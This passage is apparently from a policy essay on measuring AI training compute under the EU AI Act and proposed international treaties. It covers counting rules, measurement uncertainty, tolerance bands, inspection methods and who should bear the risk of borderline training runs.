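The Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training, although the main model learns from those scores. Counting all the compute that contributes to a model is difficult in practice because developers often use one reward model or experiment for several products, and any division of its compute among them would be somewhat arbitrary. Casper and colleagues accept that gray areas will remain and would require itemized reports so that regulators can see how developers handled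 them.

When a developer combines existing models, the choice of counting rule can also change the total tenfold. If a developer merges ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train, the Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26 FLOP. In some such cases, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, or 10^25 FLOP, arguing that merging mostly combines existing abilities. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this approach to hide compute.

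### A run at 10^25 that took 1.5 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a developer declares exactly 10^25 FLOP, and inspectors establish that the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The developer explains that the extra operations were recomputation. While a model processes a batch of text in training, it produces intermediate results that are used again to adjust its parameters. Storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them later.

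Both figures can be correct, because they describe the same computation and differ only in what they count. The European Commission excludes recomputation, so the run would be at the limit but not over it. The principles of Casper and colleagues include recomputation, so the same run would be 50% over.

However, recalculating every intermediate result once would add only a third to the total, not a half, because processing the text accounts for two of the six operations per parameter. The developer's explanation therefore accounts for 1.33 × 10^25 operations. To reach 1.5 × 10^25 by recomputation alone, the developer would have had to recalculate half of the results a second time. Inspectors should ask whether the chips were also doing work that counts toward the limit, such as generating synthetic data.

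Excluding recomputation gives a better measure of the model, because recomputation does not make a model more capable and a developer with more memory could train the same model without it. But inspectors who monitor chips will see the total number of operations, and they would need detailed knowledge of the developer's software to separate out the recomputation. A treaty that counts every operation would be easier to verify, and its members could set the limit slightly higher to compensate.

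### Model H

The guidelines contain an example of how far apart the two methods can be. The European Commission estimated the training compute of eight unnamed models, A to H, to help decide when a model should count as general-purpose. Model H is a language model with 1 billion parameters that trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50% utilization and got 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

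The description matches Meta's *Llama-3.2-1B*, a public page about a small language model that Meta released in 2024. The page gives the same 370,000 hours on the same type of chip, along with 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens. The architecture method therefore gives

6 × 1.23 × 10^9 × 9 × 10^12 ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP,

about a tenth of the Commission's figure. If this is Model H, and the chips did nothing but train it, their utilization was about 5% instead of 50%.

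Such low utilization is possible, because it is hard to keep a large cluster busy with a small model. The chip-hours may also include work that the formula leaves out. Meta made the model by pruning a larger one and then distilling from two teacher models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Running the smaller teacher over all 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, more than twice as much as training the student. But Meta separately lists 86,000 hours for generating the teachers' outputs. Even if the 370,000 hours included all of the smaller teacher's work, utilization would have been only about 16%.

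Meta's page gives no utilization figure, so the cause remains uncertain. For the student's own training, the architecture estimate is more reliable because it uses the published size of the model and its data, while the Commission's figure assumes 50% utilization. The choice of method also affects the model's legal status, because the guidelines generally treat a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The model is well above that threshold by the hardware method and below it by the architecture method. The threshold does not depend on Model H, because five of the other seven models were also above 10^23.

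An error this large is less likely near 10^25, because a developer with 10,000 chips loses a lot of money if they run at 5% of peak speed. Still, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two methods as evidence of non-compliance. The gap for Model H arose from an honest assumption about published data, and at 9.9-fold it is just below that threshold.

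### The 30% margin

Under paragraph 123 of the European Commission's guidelines, developers may estimate training compute by any method as long as they judge the estimate to be accurate within 30% of the reported figure. The Commission allows this margin because precise estimates can be difficult, for example before training is complete. Developers must document their method, assumptions and uncertainties.

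The margin sets how accurate the estimate must be and is not a tolerance on the limit. Whether a developer must notify the Commission depends on the estimate itself, as the table shows.

| Reported estimate (FLOP) | Range allowed by the 30% margin | Above the threshold of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 × 10^24 | 4.9 × 10^24 to 9.1 × 10^24 | No |
| 9.0 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 | No |
| 1.1 × 10^25 | 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.43 × 10^25 | Yes |
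| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^25 to 1.95 × 10^25 | Yes |

A developer that reports 1.1 × 10^25 must notify the Commission even though the true total may be below 10^25, and one that reports 9.0 × 10^24 need not, even though the true total may be above it. In measurement, this rule is called simple acceptance. If the margin were a tolerance, the first developer would not have to notify either.

With an error of 30% either way, the range around a reported figure includes the 10^25 threshold if the figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25. Neither the rules on notification nor the annex on estimation has a special procedure for these borderline reports. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must closely monitor its compute use and notify the Commission if the total is going to pass 10^25. A developer whose estimate is above the threshold can argue that its model poses no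 systemic risk, but that argument concerns the model's abilities, not the error in the count.

The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, which hides very small excesses over the threshold. A reported value of 1.0 × 10^25 could be rounded from 9.96 × 10^24 or from 1.04 × 10^25.

The guidelines also do not specify how often the true total should fall within the 30% margin. If developers treat this margin as a 95% range, the standard uncertainty *u* is about 15% of the reported figure. If they treat it as one standard deviation, *u* is about 30%, and nearly a third of reports would be off by more than that.

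A developer must believe that its estimate is accurate within 30%, but two estimates of the same run can both meet this requirement and still be far apart. For a run of exactly 10^25 FLOP, reports of 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.42 × 10^25 are both acceptable, though the second is 1.8 times as high. A developer that can choose its method may be tempted to choose the lower result, and it can sincerely believe that both figures are accurate within 30%.

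Erben and colleagues would remove the choice between methods by requiring both and taking the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product). However, an annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean, which is slightly lower. If the two methods give 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^25, over the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.92 × 10^24, under it. Averaging also works badly if one estimate is much better than the other. For Model H, the geometric mean would be about three times the architecture estimate.

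In May 2026 the European Commission's web page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* still had only the July 2025 text. The threshold had not changed either, although Erben and colleagues had recommended raising it to 10^26. A higher threshold would apply to fewer models but would not make each count less uncertain.

### Developers, inspectors and outsiders

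After a run ends, the developer should be able to calculate its total quite precisely. For a dense transformer with good records, the remaining errors may be only a few percent, such as the 6% that the simple formula missed for Llama 3.1 405B. Complicated runs are harder to count, especially if they include large amounts of synthetic data or trial-and-error learning. Nobody has published a test of how accurate developers' reports are. The EU requires estimates to be accurate within 30%, but without independent checks nobody can know how many developers meet that requirement.

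Inspectors may have much less information. Suppose a cloud company confirms that a customer used 10,000 H100s for 60 days but knows nothing about the software. The total would be 1.0 × 10^25 operations at 20% utilization and 3.1 × 10^25 at 60%. The inspectors also could not tell how much of the work was training. Erben and colleagues therefore say that such data gives only an upper bound on the size of a run. A customer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees all of it.

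Electricity records have the same weakness, since other kinds of heavy computing also use a lot of power. Ansari found no published figures on how often power monitoring wrongly flags other work as training. Classifiers that also use data such as network traffic have identified training with 95% accuracy, but only when operators cooperated. Recognizing a training run is also easier than measuring how much compute it used.

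Inspectors could count training compute more accurately if they had access to the developer's code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a system in which data centers keep a register of what their chips do. Inspectors then repeat part of a declared run in a data center that both sides trust and check that the results match. This would let them measure the operations in a sample of the run, much as American scientists calibrated the Soviet test site with explosions of known size. No such data center exists yet, and governments may refuse to share code they consider a military secret.

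In the opening case, the inspectors' standard uncertainty was about 10%. They could not have achieved that with chip-hours alone. They would also have needed an agreed list of what counts as training compute, and either reliable utilization logs or part of the run to repeat.

Outsiders such as journalists and independent researchers rely on what developers publish and guess the rest. Erben and colleagues report that Epoch AI's researchers found the two methods typically agreed within a factor of two, even when some inputs were guesses. This agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, because both methods can depend on the same wrong input. For example, an outsider who uses a false rumor about the length of a run to estimate both chip-hours and training tokens will get two wrong answers that agree.

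| Observer | Usually knows | Has to estimate | Available evidence on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer after training | Chip-hours, parameters, tokens | Minor operations, complicated stages of training | 6% between a simple and a detailed count of one model; the EU requires 30% |
| Inspectors with chip records only | Number of chips, hours | Utilization, number format, type of work | Threefold range from utilization alone |
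| Outsiders | What the developer publishes | Often most of the inputs | The two methods typically agree within a factor of two |

Outsiders can also estimate training compute from a model's test scores, because models trained with more compute generally perform better. This method would overestimate the compute of a developer with unusually good algorithms or data. Scores can help inspectors decide which runs to examine, but they are poor evidence that a particular run was 5% over a limit.

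A counter inside each chip would avoid much of this guesswork. Ansari notes that H100s already have counters that track floating-point operations, but they are meant for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a secure processor that attaches a "receipt" to every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Adding up the receipts behind the final model would give its training compute without revealing how the developer trained it.

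Thousands of chips share results during training, so the system would have to avoid counting the same operations twice. Petrie and colleagues also note that a developer might smuggle in outside computation disguised as ordinary training data. They think engineers can probably solve these problems, but Ansari cites estimates that secure counters could take up to four years to develop and another four to install widely. The counters' designers would also need the treaty to specify whether to include recomputation.

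## How wide a tolerance on a compute limit should be

The right width depends partly on how accurately inspectors can measure training compute, and the main official figure for that accuracy is the EU's 30% margin. The calculations below assume that the true total is within 30% of the measured total 95% of the time, which makes the standard uncertainty *u* about 15% of the measured total (30% divided by 1.96).

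### Decision points for a compute limit

The table applies the guard-band formulas, *L* / (1 − *zu*) and *L* / (1 + *zu*), to a limit *L*. It also shows the results for inspectors who can count more accurately.

| *u* | Highest reading that shows compliance (95%) | Decision point if a missed breach is nine times as costly as a false finding | Lowest reading that shows a breach (95%) | Lowest reading that shows a breach (99.9%) |
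|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.80 *L* | 0.84 *L* | 1.34 *L* | 1.90 *L* |
| 10% | 0.86 *L* | 0.89 *L* | 1.20 *L* | 1.45 *L* |
| 5% | 0.92 *L* | 0.94 *L* | 1.09 *L* | 1.18 *L* |

If *u* is 15% and the limit is 10^25 FLOP, readings between 8.0 × 10^24 and 1.34 × 10^25 prove neither compliance nor a breach. In the opening case, the developer's 9.4 × 10^24 and the inspectors' 1.05 × 10^25 both fall in this range. Even with *u* at 5%, the inspectors' reading would be too low to prove a breach at 95% confidence.

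Under the cost rule, a treaty body that considers a missed breach nine times as bad as a false finding should find a breach at any reading of 0.84 *L* or more, even though a run measured at 0.84 *L* has a 90% chance of having complied. If the body considers a false finding nine times as bad as a missed breach, it should find a breach only at 1.24 *L* or more.

These widths also depend on how statisticians interpret the 30%. If it is one standard deviation, proving a breach at 95% confidence requires a reading of almost 2 *L*, and at 99.9% the formula gives nearly 14 *L*, which is too high to be useful. If errors multiply, as they do in estimates of nuclear yields, a factor of 1.3 at 95% puts the decision points at 1.25 *L* and 1.51 *L* instead of 1.34 *L* and 1.90 *L*. Two competent statisticians could therefore derive tolerances of 51% and 90% from the same margin and the same 99.9% standard.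 A treaty should state the decision point as a number, because specifying only a confidence level leaves too much room for such disagreements.

### What a tolerance is worth in months of growth

Each tolerance can be expressed as the time the largest training runs usually take to grow by that much. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. At that rate, a 9% tolerance equals less than three weeks of growth, a 34% tolerance about 2.2 months, and a 90% tolerance about 4.8 months. Epoch AI gives a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold growth a year. At fourfold growth, the 34% and 90% tolerances equal 2.5 and 5.6 months.

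The tolerance would allow this growth only once, because the largest runs would stop at 1.34 *L* instead of *L* and stay there. The limits in the proposed prohibitions differ by up to a factor of a thousand, which is more than four years of growth. The choice of limit therefore matters much more than whether the tolerance is 10% or 30%.

The extra compute would probably also make little difference to what a model can do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that, all else being equal, small differences in training compute tend to produce small differences in performance. It avoids defining "large-scale" computing by an exact number, because that might suggest that a particular quantity is known to be especially significant. This evidence is about overall performance, and a specific dangerous ability could still emerge within a narrow range of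 compute. But nobody knows where that range would be, and it is about as likely to be just below *L* as just above it.

However, a treaty limit also has to reassure rivals. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to restrict their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same, because restricting only themselves could put them at a disadvantage. A government that sees a rival's run measured at 1.3 *L* may care less about the extra ability than about whether the rival is cheating. Washington and Moscow argued for years over nuclear tests that may have exceeded the yield limit, though any excess had limited military value.

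This is a good reason to avoid a very wide tolerance, but not a reason to set it at zero. If both governments have agreed to take no action on readings up to 1.2 *L*, a reading of 1.15 *L* is an expected result. Without an agreed tolerance, the same reading could start a dispute. The tolerance would be less reassuring if one government regularly trained at 1.15 *L* while the other kept to *L*.

### Chips built to stay under a limit

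US export controls show how precisely a company can design a product to fit under a numerical limit. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, using thresholds for a chip's performance and for how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia then designed chips for China that stayed below the data-exchange threshold, according to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University. These were the A800 and H800, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. This was legal, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, believed such chips could be nearly as good as the banned ones for training AI models.

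In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test of data exchange and added one for performance density, which is a chip's performance divided by its area. A new rule also required exporters to report planned sales to China of chips "just below the restricted threshold" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*, 2023). The government then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license.

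Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, also fell outside the notification rule. According to CSET, a data center chip could fall under the rule with a performance score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a score of 2,368 and a density of 2.90, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia preparing a China-focused variant of its B200 Blackwell AI GPU*. Its score is 1.3% below the minimum in the first combination, and its density is 9% below the minimum in the second.

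Measurement error played no part in this, because a chip designer knows and controls these figures. The case shows that a capable company plans around any number that has consequences. AI developers are few, employ engineers and lawyers, and choose the size of a run in advance, so they resemble Nvidia more than they resemble the Finnish drivers, most of whom kept to the posted limit despite a generous camera tolerance. A treaty body should expect some developers to plan their runs around whatever reading brings a penalty. The H20 also suggests that extra duties just below a limit can make companies aim lower.

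The controls also had a weakness that no tolerance could have fixed. Their thresholds measured raw arithmetic, but inference (running a trained model) also depends on other features of a chip. The think tank IFP found that the H20 was 20% faster at inference than the banned H100.

Parties to a treaty could not change a compute limit overnight without the others' consent, so they need a tolerance that still works when developers plan around it. A single government can change its own export rules much faster. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, warned that if Nvidia redesigned a chip to get past a particular threshold and still enable AI work in China, she would "control it the very next day" (Fortune, 2023). She also wanted to tell companies which abilities the government meant to deny China, instead of relying only on a technical cut-off, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt warns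 that sanctions swerving GPUs will fall under their control*. A single government can also reverse course. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) describes how the United States approved sales to China of the much more powerful H200 in December 2025.

### Four ways to set the width

The treaty proposals give negotiators little help in deciding how wide the tolerance should be. Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the limits in eight proposals but list no tolerances. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) calls for "a substantial safety margin" but gives no figure, and the margin is for a different purpose. The paper proposes that an expert panel revise the limit as algorithms improve, using tests of what models can do, and the margin would allow for the imprecision of those tests.

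A treaty could have no tolerance and treat any reading above *L* as a breach. This makes more sense for compute than for speeding, because a developer can plan a run precisely and leave a margin. If *u* is 15%, a developer that trains at 0.80 *L* has a 95% chance of a reading below *L*. It gives up about 1.7 months of growth in compute, and if an extra third of compute adds little to a model's abilities, using a fifth less should not reduce them much. The Finnish study also suggests that people leave a larger margin when they know the tolerance is small.

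But some developers will leave less room, and others will misjudge how much they need. A run at 0.9 *L* complies with the treaty but has a 23% chance of being measured above *L*, in which case the developer could lose the whole model. Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to be able to verify compliance independently. If both governments estimate the size of this run and their errors are unrelated, there is a 41% chance that at least one will measure it above *L*. A treaty with no tolerance would therefore regularly lead to false accusations between the two countries whose cooperation it most needs.

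Negotiators could instead match the tolerance to the measurement error, which puts the decision point at 1.34 *L* when *u* is 15% and the confidence level is 95%. Anyone can then check the width against the errors it covers, as with the later EU factors for car exhaust. Readings between *L* and the decision point can still have consequences. Baker and colleagues describe responding to ambiguous findings first with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. More intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of computing clusters or partial penalties could follow. They suggest partial penalties to deter a country from combining several ambiguous violations into a significant one.

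The main objection is that developers know their own totals much better than inspectors do and can exploit the inspectors' uncertainty. A developer that deliberately trains at 1.2 *L* has a 77% chance of a reading below 1.34 *L*. In the nuclear case, inspectors could average many tests, but a developer needs only one run to get the prohibited model. If better counting reduced *u* to 5% and the decision point to 1.09 *L*, the same developer would escape detection only about 3% of the time.

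To stop developers from widening the tolerance by withholding records, the treaty could base the tolerance on the uncertainty that inspectors achieve when a developer cooperates. If *u* is 10% in that case, the decision point would be 1.20 *L* for every developer. A developer that withheld its logs, leaving *u* at 15%, could then be found in breach at about 86% confidence instead of 95%.

The tolerance could also start wide and shrink as counting improves, which would let governments sign a treaty before the instruments are ready. Ansari cites estimates that secure counters inside chips would take five and a half to eight years to develop and install widely. The tolerance could fall from 34% to 20% and then to 9% as *u* improves from 15% to 10% and then 5%. It might eventually become almost unnecessary if chips had the tamper-proof caps that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose, which would keep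 them from exceeding a set number of operations. A wide tolerance is also less dangerous in the early years, because better algorithms will make a model trained at 1.34 *L* more capable later than it would be now.

Making sure that the tolerance shrinks will be difficult. Companies that have planned for 1.34 *L* will resist a lower figure, and the EU's legislature spent years deadlocked over when to end its exhaust factors. Models trained under the wide tolerance will also remain in use after it narrows. A fixed timetable would deal with the resistance, but if the new counters were late, the narrower tolerance would lead to more false findings. The treaty could instead tie each reduction to a successful test of the counting method and let the technical body lower the tolerance but not raise it.

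A fourth possibility is to lower the limit to make room for the tolerance. If *D* is the level of compute that negotiators judge dangerous, a limit of 0.75 *D* with a 34% tolerance puts the decision point at *D*. But a run of exactly *D* would still have an even chance of passing. To be 95% sure that a run it clears is below *D*, the treaty body must clear only readings up to 0.80 *D*. If it also wants to be 95% sure of a breach before finding one, the limit must be 0.60 *D*. If better counting reduced *u* to 5%, the limit could be 0.85 *D*, and honest developers could train models with about 40% more compute at the same level of safety.

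This design protects both developers and the public. But nobody knows *D*, which is why Scher and colleagues chose a low limit. If *D* is uncertain by a factor of ten or more, multiplying it by 0.60 gives a false impression of precision. Also, if the limit already includes an allowance for error and an enforcer later adds another, the same error may be counted twice.

The best tolerance for a new treaty is probably 10% to 20%, based on the accuracy that inspectors achieve with a developer's cooperation, and it should shrink as counting methods pass tests. This corresponds to a *u* of roughly 5% to 10%, or about three to six weeks of growth. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. New runs of that size would breach their limit of 10^24 FLOP under any tolerance in the table.

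### Errors that a wider band would not fix

The widths so far assume random errors and an agreed definition of training compute. Widening the tolerance would be a poor way to handle disputes about what counts. A tolerance of 34%, for example, would just cover the extra third that recomputation can add, leaving no room for measurement error. Developers with enough memory to avoid recomputation could also use that tolerance to train a larger model. Other disputes are far too large for any tolerance, such as the one over AlphaGo Zero's search, which changes the total more than 500-fold.

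An agreed list of what counts would settle most of these disputes before a run begins. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, identifies a need for standard counting methods, and compute is hard to estimate in some cases, including complex model designs. If a treaty requires approval for runs well below the limit, as Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors and the developer could agree on the planned count when the developer applies.

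Systematic error is also a poor reason for a wider tolerance. Suppose random errors give a *u* of 5%, so the decision point is 1.09 *L*, but inspectors overestimate every run on a certain chip by 20%. A developer that trains at exactly *L* on that chip has about a 97% chance of a false finding. The treaty could protect it by raising the decision point to 1.31 *L*. But if inspectors underestimate runs on another chip by 20%, a developer that knows this could choose that chip, train at about 1.6 *L* and still have an even chance of passing.

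Inspectors can remove the error itself through calibration, by repeating part of a run under controlled conditions and using the result to correct their estimates for every later run of the same kind on the same chip. The treaty should require calibration before the limit takes effect, to avoid a long delay like the one under the 1974 nuclear test treaty.

Inspectors can also introduce a systematic error by being cautious. Baker and colleagues describe a method in which inspectors measure how many chip-hours a data center used and check whether the declared work accounts for them. The inspectors assume a high utilization so that nobody can hide extra work by running chips more efficiently than expected. If they assume 50% and an honest developer's chips reached only 40%, the declared run accounts for only 80% of the chip-hours. For a run of 10^25 FLOP, the inspectors would suspect another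 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of hidden computation that never took place.

Baker and colleagues recommend that inspectors assume a utilization that developers can achieve in practice, and that they help developers reach it. As with the half-corrected estimates of Soviet tests, any caution should be built into the decision point rather than the assumed utilization.

### Computation that nobody declared

A percentage tolerance works for a declared run, but not for the unexplained computation in a data center. A data center with 100,000 H100 chips running at 40% utilization performs about 1.2 × 10^27 operations a year. If inspectors can account for 99% of those operations, the remaining 1% is still more than 10^25, enough for a whole prohibited run. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known AI data center, in Memphis, has computing capacity equal to 1.5 million H100s. At the same utilization, it could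 perform 10^25 operations in under five hours.

The uncertainty in this kind of accounting grows with the size of the data center, while the limit stays the same. Baker and colleagues warn that if a threshold is small compared with the world's total computing power, a violation could fall within the margin of error. They also note that inspections based on random samples may not distinguish small violations from statistical noise. Inspectors would therefore need other evidence about the unexplained share, such as the pattern of the chips' power use or interviews with staff.

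A developer could also combine small amounts of hidden computation from several places. Suppose inspectors can reliably detect undeclared computation of *L* or more in known data centers, and the same amount in secret ones. A developer could use 0.9 *L* in each and train a model with 1.8 *L*. Baker and colleagues suggest a buffer, with inspectors looking for half the overall threshold in each kind of data center. A developer that stayed below both search thresholds would then have less than *L* in total. The margin for undeclared computation should therefore be below the limit, even if declared runs get a tolerance above it.

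## Who bears the risk of a borderline training run

However wide the tolerance, some training runs will end too close to the limit for anyone to be sure whether they broke it. Suppose inspectors measure a finished run at 1.12 *L*, with a standard uncertainty *u* of 10% of the reading, or 0.112 *L*. The reading is 1.07 standard uncertainties above the limit. On that evidence alone, there is about an 86% chance that the developer broke the treaty. The table shows what happens under five rules from other fields.

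| Rule | Decision point | Result for a reading of 1.12 *L* |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | *L* | Breach |
| Guarded rejection at 95% | 1.20 *L* | No finding of breach |
| Guarded acceptance at 95% | 0.86 *L* | No clearance |
| Slight-breach understanding | None stated | Consultation |
| Rule modeled on ship fuel | *L* for the developer, 1.20 *L* for a cloud company | Depends on whose figure inspectors test |

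If a compute treaty excused slight, unintended breaches, as the understanding for nuclear tests does, governments would have to argue over whether 12% is slight and whether the developer meant to exceed the limit. The sulphur rules give a tolerance to the ship but not to the supplier that chose the fuel. A compute treaty could likewise give a tolerance to a cloud company that only rented out the chips but not to the developer, which chose the size of the run. A figure of 1.12 *L* from the developer's own logs would then be a breach, but the same figure from the cloud company's records would not be one in a case against that company.

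Under the cost rule, an 86% chance of a breach is enough to find one unless a false finding is more than six times as bad as a missed breach. A treaty body that lets this run pass under the 95% standard is treating a false finding as 19 times as bad.

### The argument for putting the risk on the developer

The argument has four premises about what developers can do and one about fairness:

1. The developer decides how large the run will be.
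2. The developer has the best records of the computation.
3. The developer can watch the total grow and stop before the limit.
4. The developer can plan a margin that makes a doubtful reading unlikely.
5. Whoever can most easily avoid a doubtful reading should bear the loss when one occurs.

If all five are true, the developer should lose whenever a reading leaves doubt.

According to *Recital 112* of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, training takes considerable planning, which includes setting compute aside in advance. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main run begins.

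Developers also have far more control than the designers of nuclear tests had. Nobody can stop an explosion partway when its yield nears 150 kilotons, because it is over in a fraction of a second. A cluster that needs 116 days to reach 10^25 FLOP spends 16 of them on the last 14%, which leaves plenty of time to stop. However, developers plan the pace of learning over the whole run, so a run cut short usually gives a worse model than one planned at the smaller size. Fine-tuning can also take a model over the limit after its release, so the developer has to keep counting compute.

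A developer that trains at exactly *L* has about a 12% chance of a reading of 1.12 *L* or more, but a modest margin, such as training at 0.9 *L*, reduces that chance to less than 1%. Guarded acceptance would require a much larger margin. To be 95% sure of a reading that inspectors will clear, the developer would have to train at about 0.74 *L*, giving up a little over two months of growth in compute.

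A planned margin protects a developer only if the limit stays the same. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the head of the treaty's technical body may change the limits immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts for thirty days without the approval of the member governments. A developer that had planned to finish at 0.9 *L* could be over the new limit halfway through the run. A treaty that puts the risk on developers should at least state how such changes affect runs already approved.

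The argument's weak point is that a developer controls its own total but not the inspectors' errors. A developer that used 0.97 *L* and kept careful logs has met every requirement in the premises, yet there is still about a 6% chance that inspectors will measure its total at 1.12 *L* or more. The argument is a good reason to require developers to keep accurate records and show them to inspectors, but a weaker reason to condemn a developer with good records because the inspectors' estimate is poor.

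### What could go wrong

A false finding could waste a great deal of money. Baker and colleagues assume a rental price of $2 an hour for an H100 chip. At that price and 40% utilization, the chip time for a run of 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP costs about $16 million. Under a limit of 10^27 FLOP, the equivalent run would cost about $1.6 billion. The developer might not lose the full amount if it can go back to a saved copy of the model. A copy saved 77% of the way through the run would have a reading of 0.86 *L*, low enough to be cleared even under guarded acceptance. But any fine-tuning would have to start again from that copy, and the extra computation would count toward the limit.

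Proving compliance could also expose secrets. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires governments to report all the training code and data for any run above 10^22 FLOP before it starts, and to give the technical body's staff supervised access to the data. Baker and colleagues prefer automated tests that reveal only whether a run complied, and would have inspectors read the code only if an investigation escalates that far. A company with valuable methods might accept being wrongly found in violation rather than let a rival country's inspectors see those methods, so its refusal to cooperate would not prove that it had cheated.

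If an accusation is enough to make the accused prove its innocence, a rival government could use accusations to slow down a competitor or learn its methods. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) deals with a similar problem at the International Criminal Court, where a party may object that a video could be a deepfake. The paper proposes that the objector must point to something concrete, such as a recoverable watermark or a detector alert about that file, but it would ask less of an objector who lacks access to material that the other side controls. By the same logic, a government that alleges a breach should have to identify a specific discrepancy, such as chip-hours that the declared work does not explain, and the developer should then have to answer with its logs.

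Under most proposals, states would also be responsible for what private companies do. Each party to the draft by Scher and colleagues promises not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to train above the limit. A government may not have known that a company was about to exceed the limit, but other governments may not believe this. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of Miotti and colleagues' proposal, expresses doubt that regulators independent of the government could exist in China's political system. If that is right, a Chinese regulator's finding that a Chinese company made an honest mistake would do little to reassure the US government.

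### The argument for putting the burden on the accuser

These objections favor guarded rejection, under which the run at 1.12 *L* would not lead to a finding of breach. A finding may lead to sanctions against a whole country, a heavy penalty to impose with a one in seven chance of being wrong. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a treaty whose members cannot switch off each other's chips, and expects great powers to comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputations. That incentive would be weaker if everyone knew that one in seven findings was false. Finke also argues that states are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty.

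The weakness of this approach is that the harm may be irreversible. A model takes weeks or months to train but much less time to copy, and once copies are outside the developer's control, a finding of breach may come too late. Someone can use a model that is probably illegal for as long as it takes to gather stronger evidence. Guarded rejection also rewards a developer for withholding its records.

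Baker and colleagues mention two remedies for a refusal to cooperate. Inspectors could presume that it indicates a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the treaty could make the refusal itself a procedural violation. The procedural rule is fairer to a company that is only protecting its secrets, because nobody has to guess why it refused. But the penalty would have to be severe enough that a guilty developer could not gain by refusing.

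A treaty could also require the developer to prove compliance before anyone could use the model, but require an accuser to prove a breach before anyone could punish the developer. At 1.12 *L*, the model would stay locked away and the developer would face no penalty. Each rule guards against the more serious mistake, since releasing a prohibited model may be irreversible and punishing an innocent country may wreck the treaty. The drawback is that many honest developers would have their models locked away. With *u* at 10%, a run that actually used 0.9 *L* has about a two in three chance of a reading too high for clearance, so this design needs a quick and accurate way to resolve doubtful cases.

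### How the EU divides the risk

The EU's AI Act puts most of the risk on the developer but keeps the consequences of mistakes relatively minor. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that its model will meet it. The duty can therefore arise before training ends, and the Commission considers it enough that the developer can foresee that the model is reasonably likely to reach the threshold.

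When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and the Commission will reject arguments it finds insufficiently substantiated. Before a rejection, the developer can see a draft of the decision, consult its file and respond. Contesting the classification does not suspend the duties, so the developer must assess and reduce risks while it waits. If it wins, the duties end when the Commission informs it of the decision.

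A developer that reports 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP is 12% over the threshold. The procedure has no separate defense for measurement error, but the European Commission will consider how far the model is above the threshold, which should help a developer this close to it. The developer's safety measures will not help, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

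A developer that wrongly fails to notify the Commission has more to lose. The Commission can designate its model as a systemic-risk model and may fine the developer for the failure. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold, even if that was long before the Commission found out. A developer that expects to finish just below 10^25 therefore has a good reason to notify early.

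### Why duties tolerate error better than prohibitions

A developer wrongly given a duty has to do some extra work, and in the EU it can stop if it later wins its case. Missing a developer that should have had the duty is also easier to correct, because the Commission can still apply it later. When both mistakes do little harm, regulators can use simple acceptance and spend little on measuring precisely. Under a prohibition, both mistakes do much more harm and may be permanent.

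The extra work may be useful even when the developer was not required to do it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty in which exceeding a compute threshold triggers audits instead of a ban. Auditors would test the model and check the developer's security and management. If the run at 1.12 *L* had really used 0.98 *L*, the audit would still show whether the model was dangerous, which is what the threshold was meant to indicate.

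A treaty that prohibits training runs above a limit can get some of the same benefit by also imposing duties on runs below it. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring smaller runs, which would give inspectors the training code and saved copies of the model before a run reached the limit. Inspectors could then settle many doubts while the run could still be stopped.

### Suspected breaches in the draft agreements

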